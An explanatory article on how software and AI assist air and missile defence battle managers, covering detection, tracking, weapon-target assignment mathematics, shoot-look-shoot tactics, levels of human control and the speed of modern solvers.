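# AI in air and missile defence battle management: allocating interceptors against mass missile and drone attacks

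## What does a battle manager do during a missile and drone barrage?

Air and missile defences use interceptors, which are missiles fired to stop incoming aircraft, missiles and drones. During an attack, the battle manager is the person or team who decides which interceptor goes after which target, in what order, and how many to keep back for later. *Eyes in the Sky* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, quotes the US doctrinal definition of battle management as determining "where, when, and with which force to apply capabilities against specific threats." The battle manager may work from a radar aircraft, a ship's operations room or a cabin parked near a missile battery.

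A trained crew with screens and a radio can manage two or three objects in the sky. A barrage, or saturation attack, uses enough missiles or drones at once to exceed what the defence can handle. In one night, Russia sent 84 cruise missiles and 404 drones at Ukraine, plus ballistic missiles, as Rannou reported in *Russian attacks kill 12, injure 82 across Ukraine over past day* (2026). Armed forces have given parts of the battle manager's job to computers for decades, and they now hope AI can take on more of it. Whether that helps, and what risks it brings, depends a good deal on the details of the job, which are easiest to see with a single drone.

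### One drone, step by step

Detection comes first. A radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes, and an echo strong enough to stand out makes a plot, which is a dot with a position and a time. Satellites also spot the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile at launch, and *Coalition Air and Missile Defense* (McFeely, Giachinta and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the US research non-profit MITRE, includes phone pictures of small drones among the inputs. Low-flying threats are especially hard to detect. A cruise missile flies so low that the curve of the earth hides it until it is close, as CNAS explains. Even then, both it and a slow drone can disappear among the echoes from hills, waves and road traffic, which radar engineers call clutter.

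A single dot is not much use, so software joins the dots from successive radar sweeps into a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed and identity. Two radars may each produce a track for the same drone, and the defence then shoots at it twice. Two drones flying close together may also show up as one track, and the defence then fires at only one of them. Pooling the raw plots from several radars reduces duplicates, but McFeely and colleagues note that governments are often reluctant to share sensitive data, and some may share only finished tracks.

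The battle manager then has to work out what each object is and whose it is. Friendly military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded query, airliners mostly keep to known routes, and speed and height rule out a fair number of possibilities. But an object that gives no reply may be an enemy drone or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Threat evaluation means judging what a track is, where it is going and how much harm it would do. Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, describe software that gives each aircraft a threat value with respect to the defended assets on the ground. For example, a drone on course for a power station is a serious threat to the station but hardly any threat to an airfield 30 km behind it. A rocket that will come down in an empty field may not be worth an interceptor.

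The battle manager uses the threat values to decide which effectors to use against which targets, a problem called weapon-target assignment. An effector is anything that can stop a target, such as an interceptor missile, a gun, a laser, a jammer or an interceptor drone. The choice is fairly easy when there is only one drone, because the battle manager takes the cheapest effector that can reach it in time with a decent chance of success, but it becomes a hard mathematical problem when there are a hundred.

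Firing an interceptor is quick, but many interceptors need a radar to follow the target, and sometimes to guide the missile, until the two meet. Each shot therefore uses radar time as well as a missile, which limits how many shots a battery can have in the air at once.

The last step is kill assessment, which means finding out whether the shot destroyed its target. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military publisher's guide to countering drones, lists three possible results: an all-clear, another engagement, or a warning to the sites under threat. A US patent, *Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment*, describes a flaw in conventional automatic systems, which dropped a target from automatic threat evaluation once the computer had worked out an intercept for it. If the interceptor then missed, the software was no longer evaluating a target that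 was still flying.

In practice the steps overlap. The crew assesses one shot while still identifying another track, and every new radar sweep can change a conclusion that seemed settled ten seconds earlier.

### Layers, shots and stocks

No single weapon works against every threat, so defenders arrange them in layers. McFeely and colleagues describe Israel's defences as an outer layer that aims to intercept missiles in space, a middle layer for short-range missiles and drones, and Iron Dome for smaller and slower targets, with command centres linking them. Warships also use layered defences, on a smaller scale. Bath (2020), in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes ships whose close defences include the short-range Rolling Airframe Missile and the Phalanx gun.

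If each of three defensive layers stops 70% of the objects that reach it, then out of 100 incoming objects, 30 get past the outer layer, 9 get past the middle one and about 3, called leakers, get past the last. This calculation assumes that each layer has enough shots for everything that reaches it and that the layers fail for unrelated reasons. A barrage can send more objects than a layer has shots for, and a bad track that every layer relies on would make them fail for the same reason.

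The kill probability is the chance that one shot by a given effector destroys a given target. It is the product of the chances that each step of the shot succeeds. If an interceptor works properly 95% of the time, finds the target in 90% of those cases, and destroys it in 85% of the cases where it finds it, the kill probability is about 73%. If misses are independent, a second shot raises the chance of at least one kill to about 93%, and a third raises it to 98%. The second shot adds 20 percentage points and the third only 5, though each uses a whole interceptor.

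A battle manager tracks magazine depth, the number of interceptors a defender has ready and in reserve. A battery with 48 missiles that fires two at every target runs out after 24 targets, and missiles in a warehouse don't help until a crew has delivered and loaded them. In *The New Era of Air and Missile Defense*, Isler (2026) argues that attackers now combine ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones partly to exhaust magazines. He recommends adding guns, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and electronic warfare so that expensive interceptors last longer. Isler is a retired US Air Force general and now works for Northrop Grumman, which builds command systems for air defence, an interest he discloses. His point about interceptor stocks doesn't depend on whose command system a country buys.

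### How long is there?

The time available is roughly the target's distance divided by its speed. A drone flying at 50 m/s that comes into view at 40 km leaves 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A cruise missile flying at 250 m/s that comes into view at 25 km leaves 100 seconds.

The faster object comes into view later because it flies lower. Radar waves bend slightly around the earth, and a common rule of thumb puts the radar horizon, in kilometres, at 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's height and the target's height, both in metres. An antenna at 10 m and a missile at 10 m give a horizon of 26 km. A large part of the case for radar aircraft is that they extend this horizon. Putting the radar at 9,000 m moves it out to about 400 km, which would turn 100 seconds of warning into nearly 27 minutes if the radar could pick the missile out of the clutter at that range.

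The timing is different for ballistic missiles. The rocket burns out early, and the missile coasts for the rest of its flight. Ignoring air resistance and the length of the burn, a missile launched at the minimum speed needed to travel 500 km, roughly 2,200 m/s, climbs to 125 km and lands about 320 seconds after launch. A satellite may report the launch early in those five minutes, but an interceptor that can only reach the missile over its last 40 km has about 20 seconds to do so if the missile is still travelling at 2,000 m/s. McFeely and colleagues also write that a country may have only seconds to respond, depending on the threat and how close it is.

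| Object | Assumed speed | Distance to cover | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 50 m/s | 40 km | 13 min 20 s |
| Jet drone | 150 m/s | 40 km | about 4 min 30 s |
| Cruise missile | 250 m/s | 25 km | 100 s |
| Ballistic missile, whole flight | 2,200 m/s at burnout | 500 km | about 5 min 20 s |
| Ballistic missile, last stretch | 2,000 m/s | 40 km | 20 s |

The table includes a jet drone because 50 m/s is starting to look too slow for a typical drone. Of the 172 drones that Russia launched on the night of 7 November 2026, 137 were jet-powered, according to Ukrainian Air Force figures in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026). The jet drone's speed of 150 m/s is an assumption made for the calculation.

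These are times to impact, and the battle manager can never use all of that time. For the cruise missile, which is 100 seconds away, suppose the crew needs 30 seconds to get from first echo to launch, the interceptor averages 750 m/s, and each kill assessment takes 10 seconds. The first interceptor meets the missile about 13 km out. After each miss, the crew has time to assess the result and fire again, with the second interceptor meeting the missile at 8 km and the third at 4 km. This method, called shoot-look-shoot, saves interceptors because the crew fires again only if the target survives the previous shot.

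If the crew takes 60 seconds over the launch instead of 30, it has time for two shots rather than three. With the 73% kill probability from before, the chance that the missile gets through rises from about 2% to about 7%. At 75 seconds, only the first shot meets the missile at a useful distance, and the chance rises to 27%. The increase comes entirely from the delay, since the crew made no wrong decision.

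### When everything arrives together

Suppose drones, cruise missiles and a few ballistic missiles are due to hit the same city at noon. With the figures above, the drones come into view at 11:46:40. The satellite warning of the ballistic launch can come no earlier than 11:54:40. The cruise missiles rise over the radar horizon at 11:58:20, and the ballistic missiles come within reach of the interceptors at 11:59:40.

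So the battle manager has to decide what to fire at the drones more than ten minutes before the cruise missiles appear, if they appear at all. Firing the good interceptors early may leave too few at 11:58. But if the battle manager holds them back and nothing else comes, some drones will have got through needlessly.

When several missiles arrive together, some have to wait while the battle manager deals with others. If a person needs 15 seconds to check a track and decide on a shot, they can handle six cruise missiles in 100 seconds, but twelve would take three minutes. Adding interceptors would not shorten that time. Adding crews might, but the crews would then have to agree on who is shooting at what.

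Sensors also have to divide their capacity among tasks. Bath describes a new US naval radar, the AN/SPY-6, that is meant to search for and track ballistic missiles above the atmosphere while also supporting the ship's defence against nearer threats. The power and time it uses on one part of the sky are not available for another. Attacks from several directions make this worse because some radars and launchers cover only one sector, so a battery facing north may be of little help against a missile or drone coming from the south.

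An attack from several directions usually involves several defending units, and sometimes several countries. In April 2024 Iran and its allies attacked Israel with almost 300 drones and missiles from Iran, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped to shoot them down, and US Central Command coordinated the coalition from Qatar and from centres in the United States, as McFeely and colleagues recount. Isler sees a weakness in such coalitions, because their units share a picture of the sky but still fight largely separately, and each interceptor depends on its own unit's sensor. Two batteries can then fire at the same drone while neither fires at the one next to it.

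A headquarters can prevent clashes between batteries by approving every engagement itself, but this takes time. It can instead let the batteries choose their own targets and step in only when it sees a clash. If the radio links fail, each battery commander must act alone on the last orders received.

### Four kinds of software that people call AI

A defence ministry or a manufacturer that says it uses AI for all this could mean at least four things.

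It could mean fixed engagement rules, written in advance by people. One rule might mark a track as hostile and line up a weapon if the track is fast, is descending towards the ship and gives no friendly reply. The rules don't learn from data, and an engineer can read them afterwards to see why the system fired. They do badly in situations that nobody foresaw, and simple ones can be short-sighted. *Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment* describes how a system that handles targets one at a time may recommend a weapon for the first target although that weapon would do most good against the second. In an invented example, launcher A has a kill probability of 0.8 against target 1 and 0.9 against target 2, while launcher B has 0.7 and 0.2. A system that handles target 1 first assigns it A and leaves B for target 2, for an average of 1.0 kills, whereas swapping the launchers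 would average 1.6.

An optimiser would find the swap. It is a program that compares whole plans to find the one that scores best on a formula, such as expected damage to the city. People choose the formula, and people or other programs supply the kill probabilities and threat values. If those inputs are wrong, the plan that scores best may not be the one that best protects the city.

A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect thousands of radar tracks with labels such as "drone", "bird" or "cruise missile", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. This suits recognition, where experts can often tell two things apart without being able to explain how. However, the model may misidentify an object unlike anything in the examples, and in a war the enemy keeps changing what it sends. Engineers can also train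 a model to propose which interceptors to assign to which targets, instead of using an optimiser.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are learned models too, but they train largely on text and mostly produce text. One might summarise the night's reports, answer a question about remaining stocks or help draft a defence plan the day before an attack. If asked to assign the interceptors, it would probably give a fluent answer, but the plan could still be poor or use launchers that can't reach their targets, so other software would have to check it.

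One product may well contain several of these kinds of software. For example, a learned model could label the track, fixed rules could determine whether the system may engage it, and an optimiser could pick the launcher. Asking which kind of software does each step is therefore more useful than asking whether the product "has AI".

### Who gives the order to fire

There are no settled terms for how much a system leaves to people. The US Defense Department wants more AI in its weapons, but Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A practical way to judge the human role without settling the definition is to ask what happens if the person at the console does nothing.

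At the first level of automation, the system launches nothing unless a person approves the shot. The software may still do most of the analysis and recommend an action, which the person accepts, changes or rejects. At the second level, human-supervised operation, the system fires by itself unless the person watching it intervenes. At the third level, people set the system's limits and switch it on, but nobody is involved after that.

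A battery can operate at different levels of control for different targets. Commanders often reserve the decision to engage aircraft for a higher headquarters, because a mistake could kill a friendly crew or airline passengers, but let the firing unit engage missiles on its own authority. The kind of software does not determine the level of control. Fixed rules written decades ago can fire a gun without anyone pressing a button, while a new learned model may only change the colour of a symbol on a screen.

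The time available does affect the choice, though. A person with 13 minutes to deal with one drone can easily approve each shot, but a person with 100 seconds to deal with twelve cruise missiles, at 15 seconds a decision, can approve shots at only six. Under human-supervised operation, the system could fire all twelve shots in time, and the person at the console would have the same 100 seconds to notice any mistaken shot.

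## Why is matching interceptors to targets a hard problem?

A crew with 100 seconds to assign interceptors to twelve cruise missiles would find the choice hard even with hours to make it, because whether a shot is worth taking depends on where all the other shots are going. The battle manager therefore can't settle the targets one by one. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to military and business decisions, have worked on this problem, known as weapon-target assignment, since the 1950s.

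### The formula

Start by giving each target a value, which is the harm it would do if it got through. The best assignment is then the one that leaves the least harm on average. In symbols, it makes this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The letter j numbers the targets and i numbers the interceptors. Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor i kills it, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance of a miss. The decision xᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't. Interceptors aimed elsewhere drop out because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. Πᵢ means "multiply over all interceptors", which gives the chance that target j survives every shot at it. Σⱼ means "add up over all targets".

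*On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) uses this form and requires each interceptor to go to exactly one target. Changing "exactly one" to "at most one" lets the battle manager keep some interceptors in the launcher. Like the earlier calculations, the formula treats misses as independent, so it understates the expected loss when one bad track causes several shots to miss.

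There are only four ways to divide three interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7, between two targets worth 10 and 6.

| Shots at the target worth 10 | Shots at the target worth 6 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 + 6 = 6.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 + 0.54 = 3.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 0.16 = 10.16 |

In the table, repeated shots at a target have diminishing returns because a later shot only matters if the earlier ones missed. At the more valuable target, the first shot cuts the expected loss by 7, the second by 2.1 and the third by 0.63. At the other target, the cuts are 4.2, 1.26 and 0.38. A battle manager who always takes the shot with the biggest cut would get cuts of 7, then 4.2, then 2.1, and arrive at the best plan without comparing all four plans.

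This is called a greedy rule. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, proved that it gives the best answer when the interceptors are interchangeable and each extra shot at a target adds less than the one before. So the formula alone doesn't make the problem hard. It becomes hard when the interceptors differ, as in the earlier example with two launchers, where giving the first target its best weapon spoiled the plan for the second.

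The problem in this form goes back to a 1957 discussion paper by the economist Alan Manne, *A Target Assignment Problem*, which the journal *Operations Research* published the following year as *A Target-Assignment Problem*. The abstract of the journal version compares the problem to personnel assignment, or assigning workers to jobs. In the usual version of that problem, each pairing has a fixed value, and the values add up. With interceptors, the value of a second shot depends on the first, so the terms multiply. Manne showed that a linear program, a model built only from sums, would still ordinarily come close to the right answer. *On Optimum Target Assignments*, a 1959 note, solved two simpler models and described one of them as a special case of a model by Flood.

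### Why a computer can't simply try everything

If each of 100 interceptors can be assigned to any of 50 targets, there are 50^100, or about 10^170, possible assignments. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10^161 seconds, compared with the roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds that the universe has existed.

But a huge number of options doesn't prove that a problem is hard. If the 100 interceptors are interchangeable, there are still about 10^40 ways to divide them among the targets, but the greedy rule finds the best one in 100 steps.

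When interceptors aren't interchangeable, the greedy rule can miss the best plan. In a small example, two missiles are each worth 100, and a battery has two interceptors with a kill probability of 0.875 and three with 0.75. The greedy rule sends one of the better interceptors to each missile, then one of the weaker ones to each, and the last one to either, for an expected loss of 3.9. The best plan sends both of the better interceptors to one missile and all three weaker ones to the other, for an expected loss of 3.1.

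However the crew divides the five interceptors, the two missiles' chances of survival multiply to the same number. Because that product is fixed, the sum of the two chances is smallest when they are equal. The best plan therefore splits the interceptors into two groups as close to equal in strength as possible. That is easy with five interceptors, but no known quick method always works for a hundred interceptors of differing strength.

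In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the question is whether any assignment keeps the expected loss below a given figure, and checking a proposed assignment takes only multiplication and addition. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. A method is fast if its running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, rather than doubling with every extra target, for example. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

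The web note *Weapon-target assignment problem* gives a short alternative proof, based on equal groups, that the assignment problem is hard. It starts from the puzzle of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers multiply to a chosen number, which is known to be NP-complete. The proof turns each number into an interceptor (4, for instance, becomes an interceptor that misses a quarter of the time) and adds two more interceptors to adjust the balance between two equally valuable targets. A good enough assignment exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that solved every assignment problem quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

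The proof of NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases of the general problem. A particular attack may be easy to plan for, some special cases always are, and a plan within 1% of the best may be quick to find even where the best is not. Hosein and Athans's statement that to find the best solution one must "essentially resort to complete enumeration" therefore goes further than the proof does. Pytlak and colleagues note that recent methods solve static problems with more than 10,000 weapons and targets, which nobody could do by enumeration.

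Still, the result has influenced what engineers build. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), a Bell Labs paper for the US missile defence programme, gives NP-completeness as the reason for using heuristics, methods that usually find good plans but don't guarantee the best one.

### When the attack unfolds over time

The formula covers one salvo against targets that are all known in advance, which is called the static problem. In a real attack, new targets keep appearing, each launcher can reach a given target only during a certain window, and the crew sees some results before it has to fire again. The dynamic problem is deciding what to fire now, given what might happen later.

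Matching interceptors to targets is hard partly because some interceptors may need to be held in reserve. Suppose a battery has two interceptors left, each with a kill probability of 0.7. A drone that would cause a loss of 2 is approaching, and a cruise missile that would cause a loss of 10 may follow. The battery will not have time to check whether one shot has hit either target before firing another. A second shot at the drone would cut the expected loss by 0.42. The same interceptor would cut it by 7 if the battery kept it and the cruise missile came. The battery should therefore keep one interceptor if the chance of a cruise missile is above 6%, and keep both and let the drone through if the chance is above two-thirds. The static formula does not include that chance, and whoever estimates it is partly guessing at the enemy's plans.

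Saving the most flexible weapon for later can also increase the expected number of kills. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) gives an example with two targets and two shots. The flexible shot is certain to kill target 1 and has a 90% chance of killing target 2. The limited shot has a 90% chance against target 1 and no chance against target 2. Starting with the surest kill, the flexible shot at target 1, leaves only the limited shot for target 2, so the total is one kill. It is better to fire the limited shot at target 1 first, then use the flexible shot on target 2 if the first shot worked and on target 1 if it didn't, which averages 1.81 kills.

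Simple rules for assigning interceptors can fail even in small problems. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who fires a fixed number of shots each round and learns only at the end of the round which targets are still flying. In one example, the defender faces three targets with kill probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and has three shots a round for three rounds. To have the best chance of stopping all three, it should open with two shots at the hardest target, one at the next and none at the easiest, which a single later shot will probably destroy. Shooting at the hardest targets first isn't always best, however. In another example, with kill probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 and three shots a round for two rounds, the best opening fires no shots at the hardest target.

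Dynamic programming solves such problems exactly by working backwards from the last round. It finds the best shots for every situation that could exist in that round, then uses those answers to find the best shots for the round before. The difficulty is the number of situations. Any combination of targets might still be flying, so 50 targets give 2^50, or about 10^15, possible sets of survivors, before counting new arrivals or the interceptors left.

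### Shooting, looking and shooting again

Shoot-look-shoot makes the calculation harder, but it can save many interceptors. Suppose there are ten targets and each interceptor has a 0.7 probability of destroying its target. If the crew fires two interceptors at each target straight away, it uses 20, and on average 0.9 targets get through. If it fires one at each target and waits to see the results, three targets survive on average. Firing one more at each survivor again lets an average of 0.9 targets through, but the crew uses only 13 interceptors on average.

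But thirteen is only an average. About one time in twenty, six or more targets will survive the first salvo, and a crew with 15 interceptors would run out.

Shoot-look-shoot saves even more shots when interceptors are better. Glazebrook and Washburn calculate that, with a kill probability of 0.9, it needs 1.1 shots per target on average instead of 2.

The order of the salvos also affects how many interceptors are used. If a crew has time for two salvos at a target and is willing to use three interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7, firing one and then two uses 1.6 on average. Firing two and then one uses 2.09, and the target's chance of getting through is 2.7% either way. Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, cite a proof that in the best sequence of salvos against a single target, no salvo is smaller than the one before it. Putting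 the larger salvo last saves interceptors because the crew will often not need to fire it.

In its 2011 report *Science and Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense Feasibility*, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, allows 20 seconds to assess an intercept. The last stretch of the ballistic missile's flight in the earlier table takes just as long, so a battery that can only reach the missile there has to fire all the interceptors it will use against it at once.

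The defence has time for a second shot only if it fires the first early enough, which requires fast interceptors and radars that share data. The Board modelled a defence of Europe with such a network and found that, across almost the whole region, the defence had time to check the result of its first shot before firing again. When the Board kept the same radars and missiles but made each site rely on its own radar, the defence did not have time to do this anywhere in the region.

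The crew also has to judge correctly whether each target has been destroyed, because a mistake either wastes an interceptor on a destroyed target or lets a live one through. The Defense Science Board considered an attack by 30 ballistic missiles and a kill probability of 0.85 per interceptor. Firing one interceptor at each missile, and two more only after a miss, would use 1.3 interceptors per missile on average, compared with 3 if all three were fired at once. But the Board found that wrongly declaring even a few percent of live targets dead would cancel the saving.

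Small errors in judging which missiles have been destroyed matter because the defence is trying to stop every one. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 30, it can allow each missile only about a 0.35% chance of getting through. (The Board gives 50% as the chance of stopping them all with three shots at each, but if the shots are independent it is 90%.) The first interceptor misses 15% of the time. If the crew wrongly judges 2.3% of the surviving missiles to be destroyed, that error alone gives each missile a 0.35% chance of getting through, no matter how many interceptors the crew fires at the others. A defence with a less demanding goal can tolerate more mistakes. In the ten-target example, wrongly judging a tenth of the survivors to be destroyed raises the expected number of targets that get through only from 0.9 to 1.1.

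In 2011 the Board wrote that nobody had demonstrated kill assessment with such low error rates. The US Missile Defense Agency later ran an experiment, Space-based Kill Assessment. Machi reports in *MDA Cancels Space-based Kill Assessment in ‘26 Budget Request* that the agency sought to cancel it in favour of higher priorities. Atkinson and Kress, by contrast, assume that the defender always knows whether an interceptor has killed its target, and consider this reasonable given the physics of such engagements. That seems easier to accept for a drone that falls out of the sky than for a warhead in space, which may be surrounded by pieces of its own rocket. Where the assumption fails, their model will overestimate how well shoot-look-shoot works.

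### What should the defence try to achieve?

So far the aim has mostly been to minimise expected harm, but a commander might reasonably want something else. Chen and colleagues compare three aims: clearing the attack as fast as possible, stopping every target by a deadline, and wasting as few interceptors as possible. In one of their examples, a defender fires four shots a round at two targets, a hard one with a kill probability of 0.3 and an easy one with 0.6. The table compares two opening salvos, assuming the defender makes the best choices for the same aim afterwards.

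| Measure | Two shots at each | Three at the hard target, one at the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds to destroy both | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| Chance of destroying both in one round | 43% | 39% |
| Chance of destroying both within two rounds | 85% | 87% |
| Shots not wasted on a dead target, out of the first four | 3.10 | 3.19 |

An even split is better when speed matters or both targets must be destroyed in this round. If a second round is available, the easy target can wait, so it is better to concentrate on the hard one. Concentrating also wastes fewer interceptors, because a second shot at the easy target has a 60% chance of arriving after the first has killed it.

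The differences in this example are small, and they disappear when all the targets are equally hard to hit. Chen and colleagues prove that in that case, spreading the shots evenly is best for all three aims.

The choice of objective matters far more when several missiles are heading for the same place. *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, by Hosein and Athans, gives an example in which 100 missiles attack ten equally valuable sites, ten missiles to each, and a single missile is enough to destroy a site. The defender has 200 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.6. If the defender values every missile equally and minimises the number that get through, it fires two interceptors at each. On average, 16 missiles get through and fewer than two sites survive.

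If the defender instead aims to save as many sites as possible, the best way to use a single salvo is to leave five sites undefended and fire four interceptors at each missile heading for the other five. About 51 missiles get through, roughly three times as many as before, but an average of 3.9 sites survive, more than twice as many.

The best plan changes again if the defender has time to see which missiles survive the first shots before firing more. In Hosein and Athans's two-stage plan, the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, holds 100 back for the survivors, and saves at least 7.1 sites on average without abandoning any at the start. These plans require the defender to know where each missile is going. Hosein and Athans point out that without this information, the defender can at best shoot down as many of the most dangerous missiles as possible.

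A commander also has to weigh the number of targets that get through against the number of interceptors used. Atkinson and Kress treat the two as separate measures and look for plans that can't improve on one without doing worse on the other. Against 100 targets, with a kill probability of 0.7 and time for two salvos, firing one interceptor at each target and then one more at each survivor uses 130 interceptors on average and lets 9 targets through. Firing two at each survivor instead uses 160 and lets 2.7 through, and firing three uses 190 and lets 0.8 through. The commander has to judge whether stopping about two more targets is worth another 30 interceptors, which cost $2 million to $10 million each by the figures Atkinson and Kress cite. That depends on what the targets would hit and what attacks might follow.

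Someone also has to decide how much each target is worth. In the example with three interceptors, suppose the target worth 10 is a missile heading for a city and the one worth 6 is heading for an air base. The best plan is to fire two interceptors at the city's missile and one at the base's, and this holds for any city value between 6 and about 67. Above 67, all three should go to the city's missile and none to the base's. Officials can therefore leave the exact figure open as long as they agree on whether the city should get a third interceptor before the base gets its first.

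Setting a site's value is hard because it depends on more than what is inside the site. Fighters from the air base may protect the city the following night. Hosein and Athans make a similar point about command centres, whose loss would paralyse the weapons they control. A commander may undervalue the base by counting only the lives at risk tonight, or leave a town undefended by counting only military usefulness. Commanders have to settle these values before the attack, because there will be no time to discuss them once the cruise missiles come over the horizon.

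## How can a computer find a good assignment in seconds?

When all the targets are in view, a desktop computer can now find the best plan for a single salvo of 400 interceptors against 400 targets in about half a second. The problem is provably hard in the worst case, but the test cases that researchers use are rarely that hard, and a good program can rule out huge numbers of plans without checking each one. Researchers have much less evidence about attacks that unfold over time, where simple rules and learned models are more useful.

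### Choosing from a list of patterns

A program can get round the multiplication in the assignment formula by treating a set of interceptors aimed at one target as a single option, called a pattern. It calculates the expected loss for each pattern beforehand. It then has to pick one pattern for each target without using any interceptor twice, and the total expected loss is the sum of the losses for the chosen patterns.

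Unfortunately, 400 interceptors give about 10^120 possible patterns for every target. Column generation deals with this by starting from a short list and adding only patterns that could improve the plan. (The name comes from writing each pattern as a column in a table.)

In the earlier example with two launchers, launcher A has a kill probability of 0.8 against target 1 and 0.9 against target 2, while launcher B has 0.7 and 0.2. Suppose each target is worth 10, and the list contains only A firing at target 1, B firing at target 2, and the option of leaving either target alone. The master problem is to pick the best combination from the current list. Here, that combination has an expected loss of 2 + 8 = 10.

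The program then gives each launcher a value equal to the rise in expected loss if that launcher were missing. A's value is 8 and B's is 2. The program uses these values to look for useful patterns that aren't on the list. Firing B at target 1 would leave a loss of 3 and use a launcher valued at 2, for a total of 5. The current pattern for target 1 comes to 2 + 8 = 10, so the new one is worth adding. Firing A at target 2 comes to 1 + 8 = 9, which is also below the current 10. Firing both launchers at one target comes to more than 10, so the program leaves those patterns out.

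With the two new patterns on the list, the master problem finds the swap, and the expected loss falls to 4. The prices rise to 9 for A and 7 for B. At these prices, no missing pattern would reduce the expected loss further, so the program can stop without trying the rest.

To solve the master problem quickly, the program allows fractions of patterns. On larger problems, the answer may then include half of one pattern and half of another, which no battery can fire. Extra rules called cuts remove many of these answers. Suppose one pattern uses interceptors A and B, another uses B and C, and a third uses A and C. Taking half of each uses every interceptor exactly once, so the master problem allows it. But any two of these patterns share an interceptor, so a real plan can contain at most one of them, and the program adds that limit as a cut.

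If the solution still contains fractions, the program splits the problem into branches. One branch might require interceptor A to go to target 1, while the other forbids it. The program drops any branch that can't beat the best whole-number plan found so far. Column generation with cuts and branching is called branch-price-and-cut.

Algorithms for this problem have improved quickly. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) found the best plans for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly the best plans for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) handled 10,000 of each on a laptop.

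Pytlak and colleagues tested Bertsimas and Paskov's approach on a desktop computer, using six processor cores. The case with 400 interceptors and 400 targets took 0.54 seconds. The night attack on Ukraine involved slightly more targets, 488 cruise missiles and drones, but no single battery had to deal with all of them.

The running time depends heavily on the starting list. A related method, which replaces the curved part of the formula with short straight lines, took 25 seconds on the same case from a simple starting list and 0.87 seconds from a better one. The program builds the better list by first solving a version of the problem in which interceptors can be split, then using the answer to pick patterns that are likely to be useful.

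The largest case that Pytlak and colleagues timed, with 10,000 targets and 10,000 interceptors, took 184 seconds, but a smaller case with surplus interceptors took longer. With 5,000 targets, the program needed 22 seconds for 5,000 interceptors but almost 20 minutes for 7,500, probably because a surplus allows many more ways to assign more than one interceptor to a target. A system in service would therefore need a time limit and a decent plan ready when time runs out.

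### Solving the problem again after each look

A plan made at the start of an attack soon goes out of date. Receding-horizon control updates it by running a full optimisation before every salvo. The program divides the attack into intervals and plans shots for all of them, but the battery fires only those for the first. The crew then checks which targets survived, as in shoot-look-shoot, and the program makes a new plan for the remaining targets, interceptors and intervals.

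Pytlak and colleagues simulated attacks with three intervals, running each case 200 times, and compared the results with those from firing everything in one salvo. The table gives the average total value of the targets that got through. The ranges cover four assumptions about how kill probabilities change from one interval to the next.

| Interceptors | Targets | Average loss, one salvo | Average loss, three intervals |
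|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 63 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 2,458 | 1,269 to 1,332 |
| 100 | 200 | 4,884 | 4,694 to 4,762 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,492 | 3,478 to 3,531 |

With 400 interceptors and 400 targets, about 40 targets got through either way, but their total value was roughly half as much with three intervals. Looking between salvos saves interceptors, which the defence can use on the most valuable surviving targets. When targets greatly outnumber interceptors, nearly every interceptor already has a target of its own, so looking saves little. The gain was about 2.5% to 4% with 100 interceptors against 200 targets, with no clear gain for 20 against 80.

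The computation was fast enough for most of the threats in the earlier timetable. With 400 interceptors and 400 targets, the first plan took 2.3 to 2.9 seconds on average, and later plans took less than a second. The longest average time for any plan was 3.6 seconds, with 200 interceptors and 100 targets.

These results compare the program with a single salvo, not with a simpler rule that also looks between salvos, so the improvement may come mostly from looking rather than from careful planning. The program plans as if every target now in the air will still be there in later intervals, and corrects this only after each look. It also fires every interceptor by the end, because the formula assigns no value to saving any. Pytlak and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each interceptor used.

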